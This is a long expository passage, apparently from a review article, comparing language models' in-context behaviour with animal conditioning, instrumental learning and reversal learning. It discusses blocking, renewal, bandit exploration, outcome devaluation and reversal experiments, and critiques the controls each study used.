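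Both softmax results occur because the layer keeps every token. In the tone and light example, when the light comes alone, its query matches the tokens from the joint trials. Those tokens carry the full value "food", because the tone's earlier training did not reduce the value the layer stored. The light therefore retrieves "food" as well as it would have without the first phase, so blocking does not occur.

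After extinction, the tokens from the original pairings are still stored alongside the tokens from trials without the outcome. Tokens that match the query better receive more attention. Suppose there are eight of each, and the original context raises the scores of the original eight by 2. By the softmax formula, these tokens together receive e² / (e² + 1), or 88%, of the attention. In the extinction context, the proportions reverse and they receive 12%. The response returns in the original context because the tokens from the original pairings were never erased. A delta-rule memory, by contrast, has only one matrix, and extinction subtracts the association from it. In Qiao's simulation, relearning an extinguished cue was only 1.06 times as effective as learning a new one, so almost no hidden trace of the association remained.

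The evidence for renewal in small softmax transformers comes from a controlled demonstration. Hiding the original pairings from the model at test should make renewal disappear, which would confirm the explanation.

Animals show both blocking and renewal, but each of these architectures reliably shows only one. Thomas places all these effects at a single level, signal learning. In transformers, they depend on different ways of storing the past, so passing one test of conditioning is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. A hybrid of softmax and delta-rule layers might show both effects, but Qiao has not tested one at full scale.

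### A conditioning benchmark for pretrained models

The evidence from large pretrained models is much weaker. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on 300 items, 100 of which are meant to measure classical conditioning. In each of these 100, a short dialogue repeatedly links a cue to a bad result. Two unrelated exchanges follow, and then a new request. A language model judges whether the tested model's first reply to that request avoids the earlier mistake or warns about it.

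In one example, a user asks several times for a web address that starts with "http", and each time the system warns that the protocol is insecure. A request for an "https" address succeeds. Finally, the user asks for a website's address, and the correct response is to use or recommend "https".

Scores on the conditioning items ranged from 35.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 69.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 scored 64.0%. Models averaged 17.6% on tasks that required them to suppress a habit and 75.0% on tasks that required them to prefer one option. For example, they avoided jargon after complaints 4% of the time, but chose the right directory 72% of the time. Qin and colleagues conclude that current models cannot turn negative feedback into changed behaviour.

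That conclusion goes too far, because the conditioning items have no unpaired control. The benchmark gives every item on priming (the influence of an earlier theme on later writing) a matched control, but a conditioning item includes only a contrasting trial in which the cue is absent and the action succeeds. Most models would probably choose "https" without reading the dialogue. Some of the 75.0% may therefore reflect what models would do without the dialogue, and some of the failures on jargon may reflect how strong their existing habit is.

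Another experiment by Qin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They wrote the exact cue and its consequence into an external memory that the model could use. Qwen-2.5-7B improved from 35.7% to 76.0%, but DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 69.7% to 70.0%. Most of DeepSeek-R1's errors probably didn't come from missing the association, since it failed about as often when the memory supplied it.

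The items are also closer to instrumental learning than to classical conditioning, even though the assistant's earlier actions are scripted. The warning or error follows something the assistant has done, so the model can learn to avoid an action because of its consequences. In the web address example, the final request doesn't even include the supposed cue, "http".

The human baseline adds little. Five doctoral students in computer science completed all 300 items and scored 100% in all three parts of the benchmark, but people with that training would know to use "https" before they started. The perfect score for priming is also odd, because the top band of the published scale ends at 95. As evidence of classical conditioning, the benchmark reaches the lowest grade, "resemblance only". The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

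### How paired words change inside a model

Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, examined the models' internal representations as well as their answers. They gave six open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, a sequence in which one pair of tokens repeats:

*x y x y x y x*

The models had to predict *y*. Their accuracy reached 90% to 100%, though some needed more repetitions than others. At each repetition, the researchers also measured the similarity between each model's final-layer representations of *x* and *y*. They chose pairs that covered 17 bands of initial similarity, from very unlike to nearly identical.

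While accuracy was still rising, pairs that started out dissimilar moved closer together. Once accuracy was stable, pairs with a moderate initial similarity (0.55 to 0.75) moved apart, dissimilar pairs still moved somewhat closer together, and very similar pairs hardly changed on average. Neuroscientists have reported a similar pattern in the human hippocampus, where moderately similar memories also grow more distinct. One proposed reason is that such memories compete during recall.

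Competition seems to matter in the models too. Kolling and colleagues estimated how closely the second token resembled other tokens that might have followed the first. The more it resembled them, the more the members of a pair moved apart. When they balanced competition across the bands, even very similar pairs separated when competition was high. The flat end of the original curve was therefore partly an average of opposite changes.

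Too much repetition also made two models less accurate. Llama2-7b began to decline after 40 repetitions and Mistral-7b after 3,000, although the sequences still fit in their context windows. Kolling and colleagues do not know why. An animal would not normally stop associating a cue with an outcome that keeps following it.

These measurements are detailed, but the main text of the paper describes no condition in which the same tokens recur without being paired, so repetition alone could have changed the representations. The task also contains only one pair, so a model can succeed by continuing an alternating pattern, without learning that *x* in particular signals *y*. Using several pairs in random order would have prevented this, and shuffling the same tokens would have provided an unpaired control. Like the benchmark, the study shows only a resemblance to conditioning. The experiment described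 earlier, in which disabling induction heads ruined pretrained models' predictions of artificial sequences, is better evidence that these models learn simple associations.

### Missing tests of blocking, overshadowing and latent inhibition

No known study has directly tested a large pretrained model for Kamin blocking, overshadowing or latent inhibition. The closest result is indirect. According to PromptLayer's *Do Large Language Models Learn Like We Do?* (2024), Zhou, Frank and McCoy found that larger models adapted more to unexpected sentence structures than smaller ones did. Error correction predicts stronger adaptation after a surprise, but this result does not show that cues compete for a shared error.

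In overshadowing, an animal learns less about a cue because another cue accompanies it from the start. Like blocking, this follows from the Rescorla-Wagner rule because the two cues share one error. Qiao simulated learning with one cue three times as salient as the other. Under the delta rule, the weaker cue gained 0.135 of the strength it would have gained alone. With softmax attention the ratio was 1.000, which means there was no overshadowing.

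Latent inhibition is slower learning about a familiar stimulus. In a 1959 experiment by Lubow and Moore, animals that had met a stimulus ten times without consequence later needed 26 trials to learn what it signalled, compared with 19 for a new stimulus. *Human latent inhibition* (Byrom, Msetfi and Murphy, 2018) reviewed 59 studies of people. Most reported slower responses to the familiar stimulus, but none had the controls needed to show that familiarity alone was the cause.

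The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict latent inhibition. If a new cue comes without an outcome, both the prediction and the outcome are zero, so there is no error and nothing changes. Later theories therefore let the learning rate depend on experience. In Pearce and Hall's theory, for instance, an animal pays more attention to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. Qiao built a version of delta-rule attention on this idea. In a simulation, it learned 1.75 times as fast about a cue whose outcome kept changing as about one whose outcome was constant. This modification raised accuracy by only 0.0033 on a task with little noise and not at all on a noisier one.

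Softmax attention could produce something like latent inhibition by averaging. If a cue appears ten times alone and then ten times with an outcome, and the model weights all twenty occurrences equally, the response reaches only half its full strength. Byrom and colleagues raise a similar possibility for people. In one of their examples, 80 exposures without the outcome reduce the overall contingency between stimulus and outcome from 1 to 0.2, so a person who takes the whole experiment into account has good reason to learn slowly. To rule out averaging in a model, an experimenter could compare its response when the unpaired occurrences come first with its response when the same occurrences are mixed in with the pairings. If the model is only averaging, the two responses should be the same.

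### Blocking by reasoning

Even a clear case of blocking in a pretrained model could reflect either conditioning or reasoning, because people can block a cue by reasoning about it. In two large online studies by Schmidt and De Houwer, participants responded to colours while task-irrelevant words or shapes tended to appear with particular colours. Participants learned these regularities without being told to, but showed neither blocking nor overshadowing. Both effects appeared when the researchers told participants to learn which stimuli went together.

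Schmidt and De Houwer conclude that people learn about the blocked cue and then discount it. A person might reason that because one cue already predicts the outcome, they can't tell whether the other does too. Blocking alone therefore cannot identify an associative process in a learner that can reason. Their finding doesn't show that all blocking is deliberate, because rats get no instructions, and a procedure in which people barely attend to the cues may be a poor test of cue competition.

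A language model that writes out its reasoning could likewise show perfect blocking without any process like the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Asking for an immediate answer makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a large model may make the same inference in a single pass through its layers. The small softmax models showed almost no blocking, so blocking in a large softmax model would probably have to come from computation across several layers. That computation could be a learned form of error correction, which other researchers have found in transformers trained for the purpose, or it could be closer to inference.

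A suitable test could use the log of an invented machine, with all the conditions in one prompt:

1. In the first phase, "mip" comes before "lomp" eight times, and "dax" comes before "tarv" eight times, so that the log has two possible outcomes.
2. In the second phase, "mip" and "fep" together come before "lomp" eight times. So do "zub" and "kel", which are both new.
3. The experimenter compares the probability of "lomp" after "fep" alone with its probability after "kel" alone.

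"Fep" and "kel" have appeared equally often with "lomp", so a model that records only co-occurrence should predict "lomp" equally after either word. Blocking would make "lomp" less likely after "fep" than after "kel". The experimenter would also swap the roles of the words and shuffle the order of the second phase.

Two variations would help identify the process behind blocking. If the model corrects errors trial by trial, blocking should grow gradually as the first phase gets longer, following 1 − (1 − *αβ*)ⁿ for *n* pairings. If the model makes an explicit inference, blocking might appear more suddenly, once a few pairings have made the relation obvious. The experimenter could also compare a prompt that only continues the log with one that includes a question about which signals matter. If "fep" lost strength only under the second prompt, the model would resemble Schmidt and De Houwer's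 participants more than Kamin's rats.

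## Do language models learn from reward and punishment?

Instrumental learning, the third of Thomas's levels, is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. Language models can learn this way from feedback in a prompt, although they learn far more from success than from failure. Older models also tended to stop exploring too early. Models that reason in writing before they act still have this weakness, but to a lesser degree. It is unclear whether language models' behaviour is closer to deliberate action or to habit, because no known study has given one the standard test for telling the two apart.

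### The bandit task

Many of these experiments use a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player chooses repeatedly among several machines with different, unknown payout rates and usually sees only what the chosen machine pays. The player has to balance exploitation (playing the machine that looks best so far) with exploration (trying the others in case one is better). Researchers often measure performance as regret, the reward the player misses by not always choosing the best machine.

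A simple learner keeps an estimated value *V* for each machine *a* and corrects it after every play:

*V*(*a*) ← *V*(*a*) + *α*[*r* − *V*(*a*)]

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule for one cue at a time, with the reward *r* in place of *λ* and a single learning rate *α*. The values then determine the probability of each choice:

*p*(*a*) = exp(*βV*(*a*)) / Σₖ exp(*βV*(*k*))

With a high *β*, the learner almost always takes the machine with the highest value. With a low *β*, it chooses more randomly.

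Suppose machine A pays one point 40% of the time and machine B pays one point 60% of the time. Both values start at 0.5, and *α* is 0.5. Five trials might go like this:

| Trial | Choice | Reward | Prediction error | *V*(A) afterwards | *V*(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | A | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | A | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 4 | A | 1 | +0.625 | 0.688 | 0.25 |
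| 5 | B | 1 | +0.75 | 0.688 | 0.625 |

B is the better machine, but bad luck on the first trial made it look worse. Choosing B on trial 5 is exploration, and it corrects most of the mistake. The chance of that choice is 29% if *β* is 2, but only 10% if *β* is 5. A learner that kept plain averages and always chose the machine with the higher one would never have gone back to B, because B's average would stay at zero and A's would stay above zero after its first win.

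### Learning labels from reward alone

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could learn to classify text without labelled examples. In one task, the model had to assign bank customers' questions to 77 categories. After each guess, the prompt showed only whether the guess was right. The other four tasks had between 6 and 150 categories.

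The models barely learned when the prompt contained all their earlier guesses. They learned well when the software kept only the correct guesses and made their answers more random, which encouraged exploration. But accuracy sometimes dropped sharply before it recovered. Monea and colleagues therefore tried a different source of randomness, putting a random tenth of the past successes in the prompt for each new question. Accuracy then generally rose more steadily. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 6.2% to 72.2% on the bank questions. Qwen models of every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters improved, but the smaller ones levelled off sooner.

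Removing or inverting the feedback eliminated almost all of the gain, so most of it came from the reward rather than from reading many bank questions. The models also learned, though less well, when numbered labels replaced the category names. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.8% to 27.6% on the task with 150 categories, and without feedback it did not improve on numbered labels.

It is less clear how much of that learning the model does. Once the software has deleted every wrong guess, the prompt is a list of correctly labelled examples, and a model can use it without understanding reward. Monea and colleagues reply, correctly, that the model still had to find the right answers by itself, but the software decided which of its answers to keep. Better evidence comes from a version in which the random sample included both right and wrong guesses. The model had to use the feedback to tell them apart,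 and it still learned, though less.

### Why failure teaches so little

Punishment should make an action less likely, but a record of a failed action contains the action itself, and repetition makes text more probable. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies this conflict in agents, which are models that act in several steps and receive the results. The software carries out the agent's action and reports that it failed, so the failure is not in doubt. The paper examines whether this report makes the agent less likely to choose the same action next. Small models often repeat the action that has just failed.

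The same paper describes a mathematical model of repeated attempts at software repairs. Assuming that the attempts are independent overestimates the chance of success within three tries by 17.4 percentage points. A failed attempt in the context may make the next one worse, but failures would also cluster if some repairs were harder than others.

Monea and colleagues suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about a mistake to learn from it. This seems plausible, since written reasoning lets the model name an alternative before its tendency to repeat earlier actions determines the next one. If so, learning from punishment would be quite different from learning from reward, which did not require written reasoning in their experiments.

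### Early failures to explore

The most discouraging bandit results come from older models. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In five of ten runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best button in the last 50 of 100 rounds. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the button with the highest average reward so far, did about as badly, failing in 48% of runs. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that explores while its estimates are uncertain, failed in 1%.

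With some prompts, the model had the opposite problem and kept choosing all the buttons about equally often, never settling on the better ones. The only combination of model and prompt that worked used GPT-4, a hint to balance exploration with exploitation, written reasoning, and a table of average rewards that the software had calculated. Without the table, the same prompt failed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that such a summary would be hard to produce in more complex settings, where a player may try each option only a few times.

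These results are consistent with the success on bank questions, where experimenters added randomness to the answers or the prompt and the category names often suggested the right answer. The five buttons gave the model no such clue, so it had to choose for itself when to try one that looked worse.

### Unequal learning from gains and losses

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, measured how strongly a model responds to good and bad outcomes. Claude v1.3 visited each of four imaginary casinos 24 times, choosing between two slot machines on each visit. The researchers fitted the value rule above to its choices, with separate learning rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. The rates were 0.87 and 0.10, respectively. People show the same bias, but less strongly.

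With rates this unequal, even a poor machine looks attractive. On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the average value of a machine that wins with probability *p* settles at

0.87*p* / [0.87*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)]

This is about 0.74 for a machine that wins a quarter of the time and about 0.96 for one that wins three quarters of the time. The order is still correct, but the two machines look much more alike than they are.

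The bias reversed when the prompt also stated what the other machine would have paid. The model then learned more from bad news than from good news about the machine it had not chosen, which amounts to favouring evidence that its choice was right. The bias disappeared for outcomes that the prompt attributed to someone else's play.

Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The transformers developed the same three patterns and outperformed both Claude and people, so the bias may be a sensible strategy for such games. But the fitted rule had no term for a tendency to repeat the previous choice, so a player who sticks with a machine after a loss looks like one who learns little from losses. There is good evidence that Claude treated its own outcomes differently from other people's, but the learning rates are less certain.

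### Relative value

*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) reports a different bias in four chat models. In one of its five tasks, the machines came in pairs that paid averages of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After every choice, the models saw what both machines paid. They then chose between machines from different pairs, without feedback. A player who has learned the average payouts should take the $21 machine over the $18 one, but a player who has learned only which machine was better in each pair will prefer the $18 one.

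An ideal player would choose the machine with the better relative standing in 62.5% of these tests. The models did so in 72.1%, and in 92.6% when the earlier prompts had stated which machine in each pair paid more. Across all five tasks, adding these comparisons to the prompts raised accuracy on the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered accuracy on new combinations from 77.1% to 73.4%.

Chat training did not cause all of this bias, since the base model Gemma-7B also showed it when the prompt included comparisons. With the comparisons, the difference in relative value predicted the activation of 72% of the units in the model's final layer, versus 3% without them. Hayes and colleagues did not intervene on those units, so this is a correlation.

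A person who stores only relative values has lost the original amounts, whereas a language model still has every payout in its context. In earlier work by the same group, the bias almost disappeared when models were prompted to estimate the payoffs before choosing. The bias therefore seems to come from how a model uses the payouts in its context when it answers immediately.

### Models that reason before acting

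The tests of Claude and the four chat models required an answer without an explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared models with and without written reasoning, using data from people who had done the same tasks. They separated two kinds of exploration. In random exploration, the player simply chooses less predictably. In directed exploration, the player deliberately tries the options about which least is known. Their formula for the probability of choosing machine *k* covers both:

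*p*(*k*) ∝ exp{*β*[*Q*ₖ + *φS*ₖ + *ρR*ₖ]}

*Q*ₖ is the machine's estimated value and *S*ₖ is the uncertainty about it. *R*ₖ is 1 if the player chose the machine last time and 0 otherwise, so the formula includes a tendency to repeat the last choice. A low *β* means more random exploration, and a positive *φ* means directed exploration.

In a ten-round game with two machines, models without reasoning showed little directed exploration. Reasoning raised it to around the level of the 45 human players, and in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini above it. A harder game had four machines whose average payouts drifted over 300 rounds. There *φ* was negative for every model, with or without reasoning, which means that they tended to avoid uncertain machines. Models typically exploited most around round 50, as if they had assumed that the payouts were fixed. Reasoning still reduced their regret considerably,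 in some cases to nearly the level of the 31 people. (Rewards that switch abruptly, rather than drift, are the subject of reversal learning.)

In ordinary bandit tasks, a poor score could come from how the player collects evidence or from how they use it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that separates the two. One special button out of four shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and is then scored only on whether they name the special button. By Bayes' rule, a single red raises the probability that a button is special from 25% to 37.5%, and a single green lowers it to about 6%.

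The researchers then calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player had collected. The sampling loss is the difference between the best possible score and this rate, and the inference loss is the difference between this rate and the player's actual score. Extended reasoning cut the inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. The best possible score was 67.8%. People succeeded in about 61% of games, and the best models did about as well. Several reasoning models used the evidence as well as people or better, but every model collected worse evidence than people did.

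More thinking time does not explain the difference. One open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning in the sampling rounds and only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer, yet its reasoning helped the final answer more. Guiomar and colleagues found a weakness in choosing what to find out next, rather than a general tendency to explore too little. This weakness could produce too little exploration in one game and too much in another. In this game, the best way to collect evidence is to keep testing the button that looks most likely, so a player can do badly by exploring too much. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose its tests almost independently of what it had seen.

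Researchers still treat this as a problem to solve. *DORA Explorer* (2026), for example, proposes a method that pushes models to explore early in a bandit task and exploit later. But neither human comparison included the leading models of late 2026, so the current gap may be smaller.

### Goal-directed action or habit?

A rat that presses a lever for food might do so because it expects food and wants it. Or the sight of the lever might trigger the press through habit. Psychologists separate the two with outcome devaluation:

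1. The rat learns to press the lever for a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, typically by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill.
3. The rat gets access to the lever again, but no food follows, so it cannot learn anything new from pressing.

A rat that presses for the food should now press less, while one that presses from habit should carry on. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that rats usually press less after moderate training but often keep pressing after extensive training. This pattern is harder to produce in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) notes that five attempts to create habits in healthy people through long training all failed.

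Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of the outcome devaluation test for agents that learn from rewards through changes to their weights, but they have not run it. Experimenters would train one copy of the agent briefly and another at length, devalue the outcome, and then test both copies without feedback. They would also check whether each copy can still identify which response earns which outcome, because an agent that can't might keep responding without having a habit. No known study has run outcome devaluation on a language model, either in this form or within a prompt.

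A version for a prompt could use a log in which pressing "mip" earns copper tokens and pressing "dax" earns silver ones, each worth one point. Later entries, with no presses in them, would show that copper tokens no longer buy anything. A model that chooses based on the outcome should then prefer "dax", while one that repeats whatever came before a success should still choose both. The experimenter could make "mip" worthless in half of the prompts and "dax" in the other half. The log should contain ten presses in some prompts and several hundred in others. If the model ignored the change only after a long log, the result would look like a habit. But repeated text could have this effect even without rewards, so another control would repeat the presses just as often and leave the rewards out.

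The model could pass this test without planning. It could store which outcomes usually follow each action, without representing the steps between them, and combine this with what the outcomes are worth now. To detect this shortcut, an experimenter has to change where an action leads while keeping the value of the outcomes the same.

The two-step task, a game for people, offers related evidence. The player chooses a spaceship that usually flies to one planet but occasionally to another, and then finds treasure or not. If a rare flight leads to treasure, a player who simply repeats rewarded choices will take the same spaceship again, while one who understands the flights will switch to the spaceship that usually goes to that planet. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes this switch as characteristic of planning. According to Schulz and Scheuber, GPT-3 showed signs of such planning.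 This result suggests goal-directed choice, but the value of the treasure never changes, so the task does not replace a devaluation test.

The closest thing to evidence of habit comes from *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026). In its main example, an agent has picked up a book and carried it to a shelf, and a desk is also available. The recent actions suggest putting the book on the shelf. That is right if the task is to shelve the book, wrong if the task is to put it on the desk, and premature if nobody has stated a task. The paper found that models can choose a concrete action because the context suggests it, without checking that it serves the user's goal. This resembles a habit because a cue triggers an action whatever the goal, but the evidence goes no further than that resemblance, since no reward had strengthened the action.

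### Chains of actions

Agents routinely carry out long sequences of actions, which may suggest that they easily pass Thomas's fourth level, chaining. They tend to become less reliable as the chains grow, and there is no obvious maximum length to use as the score for Thomas's test.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured this decline on tasks with 2 to 32 dependent steps. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. At that rate, an agent that completed 90% of two-step tasks would complete about 61% of 32-step tasks. The paper attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the text. Limiting how much context the agent could see made the decline steeper, and the odds halved with each doubling. Putting all the operations in one prompt lowered success but left the rate of decline about the same. The paper's explanation is reasonable, but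 the limited-context result supports it only weakly, because cutting the context may also remove information the agent needs.

None of this shows that the agents learned a chain from its consequences. A rat that learns to press a lever and then climb a pole has no instructions, and only the food makes the sequence worthwhile. An agent usually receives a description of its goal and tools, and its training text contains many plans and procedures, so it may know the right sequence before it starts. In that case, success shows that it can plan or follow instructions, and failure may mean that it lost track of the plan.

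Removing the instructions from the prompt is a useful first control. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) does this for the two-step task with models of human choices. One version of the prompt describes the spaceships, planets and goal, while another contains only the record of play. Games presented without their rules, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, are a stronger version of this control.

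A proper test of chaining could use four invented actions and reward the model only after it performs all four in a certain order. Each correct action would produce a signal for the next one. The experimenter would choose the order at random for each prompt, so that the model couldn't get it from general knowledge, and would compare the results with a version that gave rewards regardless of order. The experimenter could also start the model with the signal that normally follows the second action. A model that had learned the links should continue with the third action, whereas one that had memorised the whole list might start from the first.

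*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers a way to examine a model's activations during such a test. It varies the layout of a grid without changing its difficulty, and checks whether the activations contain information about the goal before and after the model reasons. The paper also warns that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal, which applies to chains too.

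### Reinforcement or inference?

A prompt about slot machines and winning money makes the problem nearly explicit. A model could read the record, work out which machine pays best and choose it, as a person could after watching someone else play, without anything having strengthened the action itself. Some of the results fit this account well. Claude v1.3 did better when the prompt included the outcomes of another player's choices, and its final regret fell from 0.07 to 0.02. GPT-4 explored successfully only after software had turned its experience into a table of averages.

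Behaviour that relies on inference could still count as instrumental learning, which the definition says requires learning from the consequences of one's own actions. A rat that stops pressing a lever for a devalued food also acts on what it knows about outcomes. But inference would rule out the simpler account in which reward strengthens a response directly. It would also mean that a model's success depends partly on general knowledge of games, so that success would be poor evidence for a separate third level of learning.

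Schulz and Scheuber propose two controls. When a prompt changes a model's behavior, researchers give the same prompt to models from other developers and ask them to predict the result. If they correctly predict the direction and size of the change, the experiment cannot distinguish a learning process shared with animals from a plausible continuation of the text. When training changes a model's weights, researchers give a description of the training to a copy without that training. If the copy behaves the same way as the trained model, the description was enough to produce the behavior.

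Their own earlier experiment shows why the second control matters. Pairs of identical small language models carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model in each pair received rewards that depended on its actions. This is close to the yoked control from animal research. The model whose rewards depended on its actions later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs, which is good evidence that the contingency affected in-weights learning. But the researchers did not test a copy that had only read about the training, so they cannot yet rule out that a description would have had the same effect.

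The most direct test within a prompt would be to change the goal after the record is complete. The model plays for points, and the experimenter then adds a final line stating that the lowest score wins. If the model immediately switches to the machine that gave fewer points, it has learned what each machine does and is using that knowledge for the new goal. If it keeps choosing the machine that gave more points, even though it can still correctly identify the one that gave fewer, then reward has strengthened the choice itself. To rule out the effect of repetition, the experimenter would show the model a record in which both machines appear equally often.

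## Do language models reverse what they learned, and get better at learning?

Language models can abandon a choice that is no longer rewarded, although the models tested so far tend to stick with it longer than people do. Comparative psychologists cared more about whether an animal gets faster at switching with practice, and no known study has established that a language model does. Some neural networks learn how to learn, but they gain this ability over many rounds of training. There is still little evidence that a pretrained model can gain it within one prompt.

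### Why psychologists counted reversals

In a typical reversal experiment, an animal learns that a black alley leads to food and a white one does not, and the experimenter then switches which alley has the food. A single reversal reveals little, because ordinary learning from reward can replace the old habit with a new one. Bitterman therefore distinguished rats from fish by whether they improved over a long series of reversals. An animal that relearns faster each time has learned something more general than which alley currently has the food.

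Fish did improve in some later experiments, but sometimes in a different way from other animals. In *Further studies of reversal learning with singly presented stimuli*, Woodard and Bitterman found that pigeons got quicker at holding back from the unrewarded colour, while goldfish simply responded faster to the rewarded one. In *Successive Discrimination Reversal (SDR) Performance of the Parakeet, Chicken and Rat*, parakeets did better than rats and chickens.

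An animal could also improve over successive reversals without learning anything about reversals as such. Katz notes that species that improve also show proactive interference, in which older memories disrupt newer ones. If an animal's memories of "black" and "white" cancel out, it starts each reversal without a strong preference and has less to unlearn, so it could make fewer errors.

### Harlow's learning sets

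Harry Harlow of the University of Wisconsin tested whether monkeys got better at learning new problems. In the experiments he published in 1949, a monkey chose between two objects, one of which always covered food. The objects changed sides unpredictably, and after a set number of trials Harlow replaced both with new ones. The monkey could only guess on the first trial of each problem, so the second trial showed how much it had learned from a single outcome. The monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time in the first eight problems and more than 90% of the time in the last 112 of the 344 problems. Harlow said they had acquired a "learning set".

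Harlow's student Marvin Levine later described the monkeys' strategy as "win-stay, lose-shift", meaning that they chose the same object again if it had food under it and otherwise chose the other one. The strategy also works for reversals. According to Thomas's *Learning to learn*, an animal that has been through enough reversals often needs only one unrewarded trial to detect the next. In 1942, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson had already distinguished learning within one problem, which he called proto-learning, from the increase in its speed from problem to problem, which he called deutero-learning.

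In 1974, J. M. Warren withdrew the idea that learning sets were a good way to rank species, because the problems were visual and primates see much better than most other mammals. In figures he had published in 1965, a rhesus monkey was right on 85% of second trials after 400 problems, while a rat and a squirrel were right on only 60% after 1,800. Rats do far better with smells. In Bailey and Thomas's oddity problems with scented balls, three rats averaged 87% on the second trial of problems 16 to 30, when guessing would have given 33%.

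Thomas puzzled for decades over where learning sets belong in his hierarchy and finally put them at level 5, with concurrent discriminations. His reason was that both involve many separate choices, learned one after another in learning sets and at the same time in concurrent discriminations. This is not very convincing, because a horse that remembers 20 pairs needs a large memory, whereas a monkey with a learning set needs to remember only the last outcome and apply the same strategy to objects it has never seen. Thomas concedes that others might call this a concept, but doubts that anyone could prove that an animal follows such a rule.

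### A reversal game for three language models

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, gave DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 a game in which a space explorer chooses between planets E and V. Each choice won or lost 100 coins. In some stretches, E won 80% of the time and V 20%. In others the odds were reversed, and in the rest both planets won half the time. A new stretch began once at least seven of the last ten choices had matched a target planet (normally the better one), or after 16 choices.

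On the fixed schedule, the stretches cycled through E better, neither better, and V better, in that order. On the random schedule, either of the other two kinds of stretch could come next. Each model played 200 runs of 250 trials on each schedule.

The prompt listed all earlier choices and outcomes and included a warning that the better planet might change several times. The model had to answer with a single letter, which prevented visible reasoning. The paper does not report settings for hidden reasoning, however. The results were similar when the researchers named the planets in the opposite order or used other letters.

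| Player | Schedule | Shifts after a loss | Perseveration (trials) | Regret after a switch (coins) | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 117.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120.0 |
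| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131.1 |
| People | Not stated | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137.4 |

Perseveration is the number of trials a player keeps choosing the formerly better planet after a switch. Regret here is the expected number of coins lost by choosing the worse planet, counted over at most 20 trials. After a win, all the models chose the same planet again more than 93% of the time.

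### How rigid were the models?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models adapt rigidly. This is hard to dispute for DeepSeek-V3.2, which almost never switched planets after a loss and won less often than a player would by flipping a coin. A coin-flipper would on average win half the trials in every stretch, or 125 of 250.

The case against the other two models is weaker, because a single loss is often bad luck. Suppose a player is 90% sure of being on the better planet. That planet loses 20% of the time and the worse one 80%, so after one loss the probability of being on the better planet is

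0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

The player should stay after one loss but leave after a second in a row, when the probability falls to 0.36. (This ignores the stretches in which the planets are equal and the chance of a switch between the two losses.) So shifting after half of all losses, as people did, is not obviously better than shifting after a quarter of them. The coin-flipper would also shift after half its losses and would persevere for only one trial on average, so by these two measures it would look more flexible than people.

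Being slow to shift hurt Gemini-3-Flash's results only a little. On the random schedule, it won almost as often as people and had less regret. But wins don't distinguish well between players here, because even a player who always knew the better planet would win only about 170 times. Choosing well also makes the next switch come sooner, which limits good players' scores. The human scores seem to come from an earlier experiment, so the comparison is only rough.

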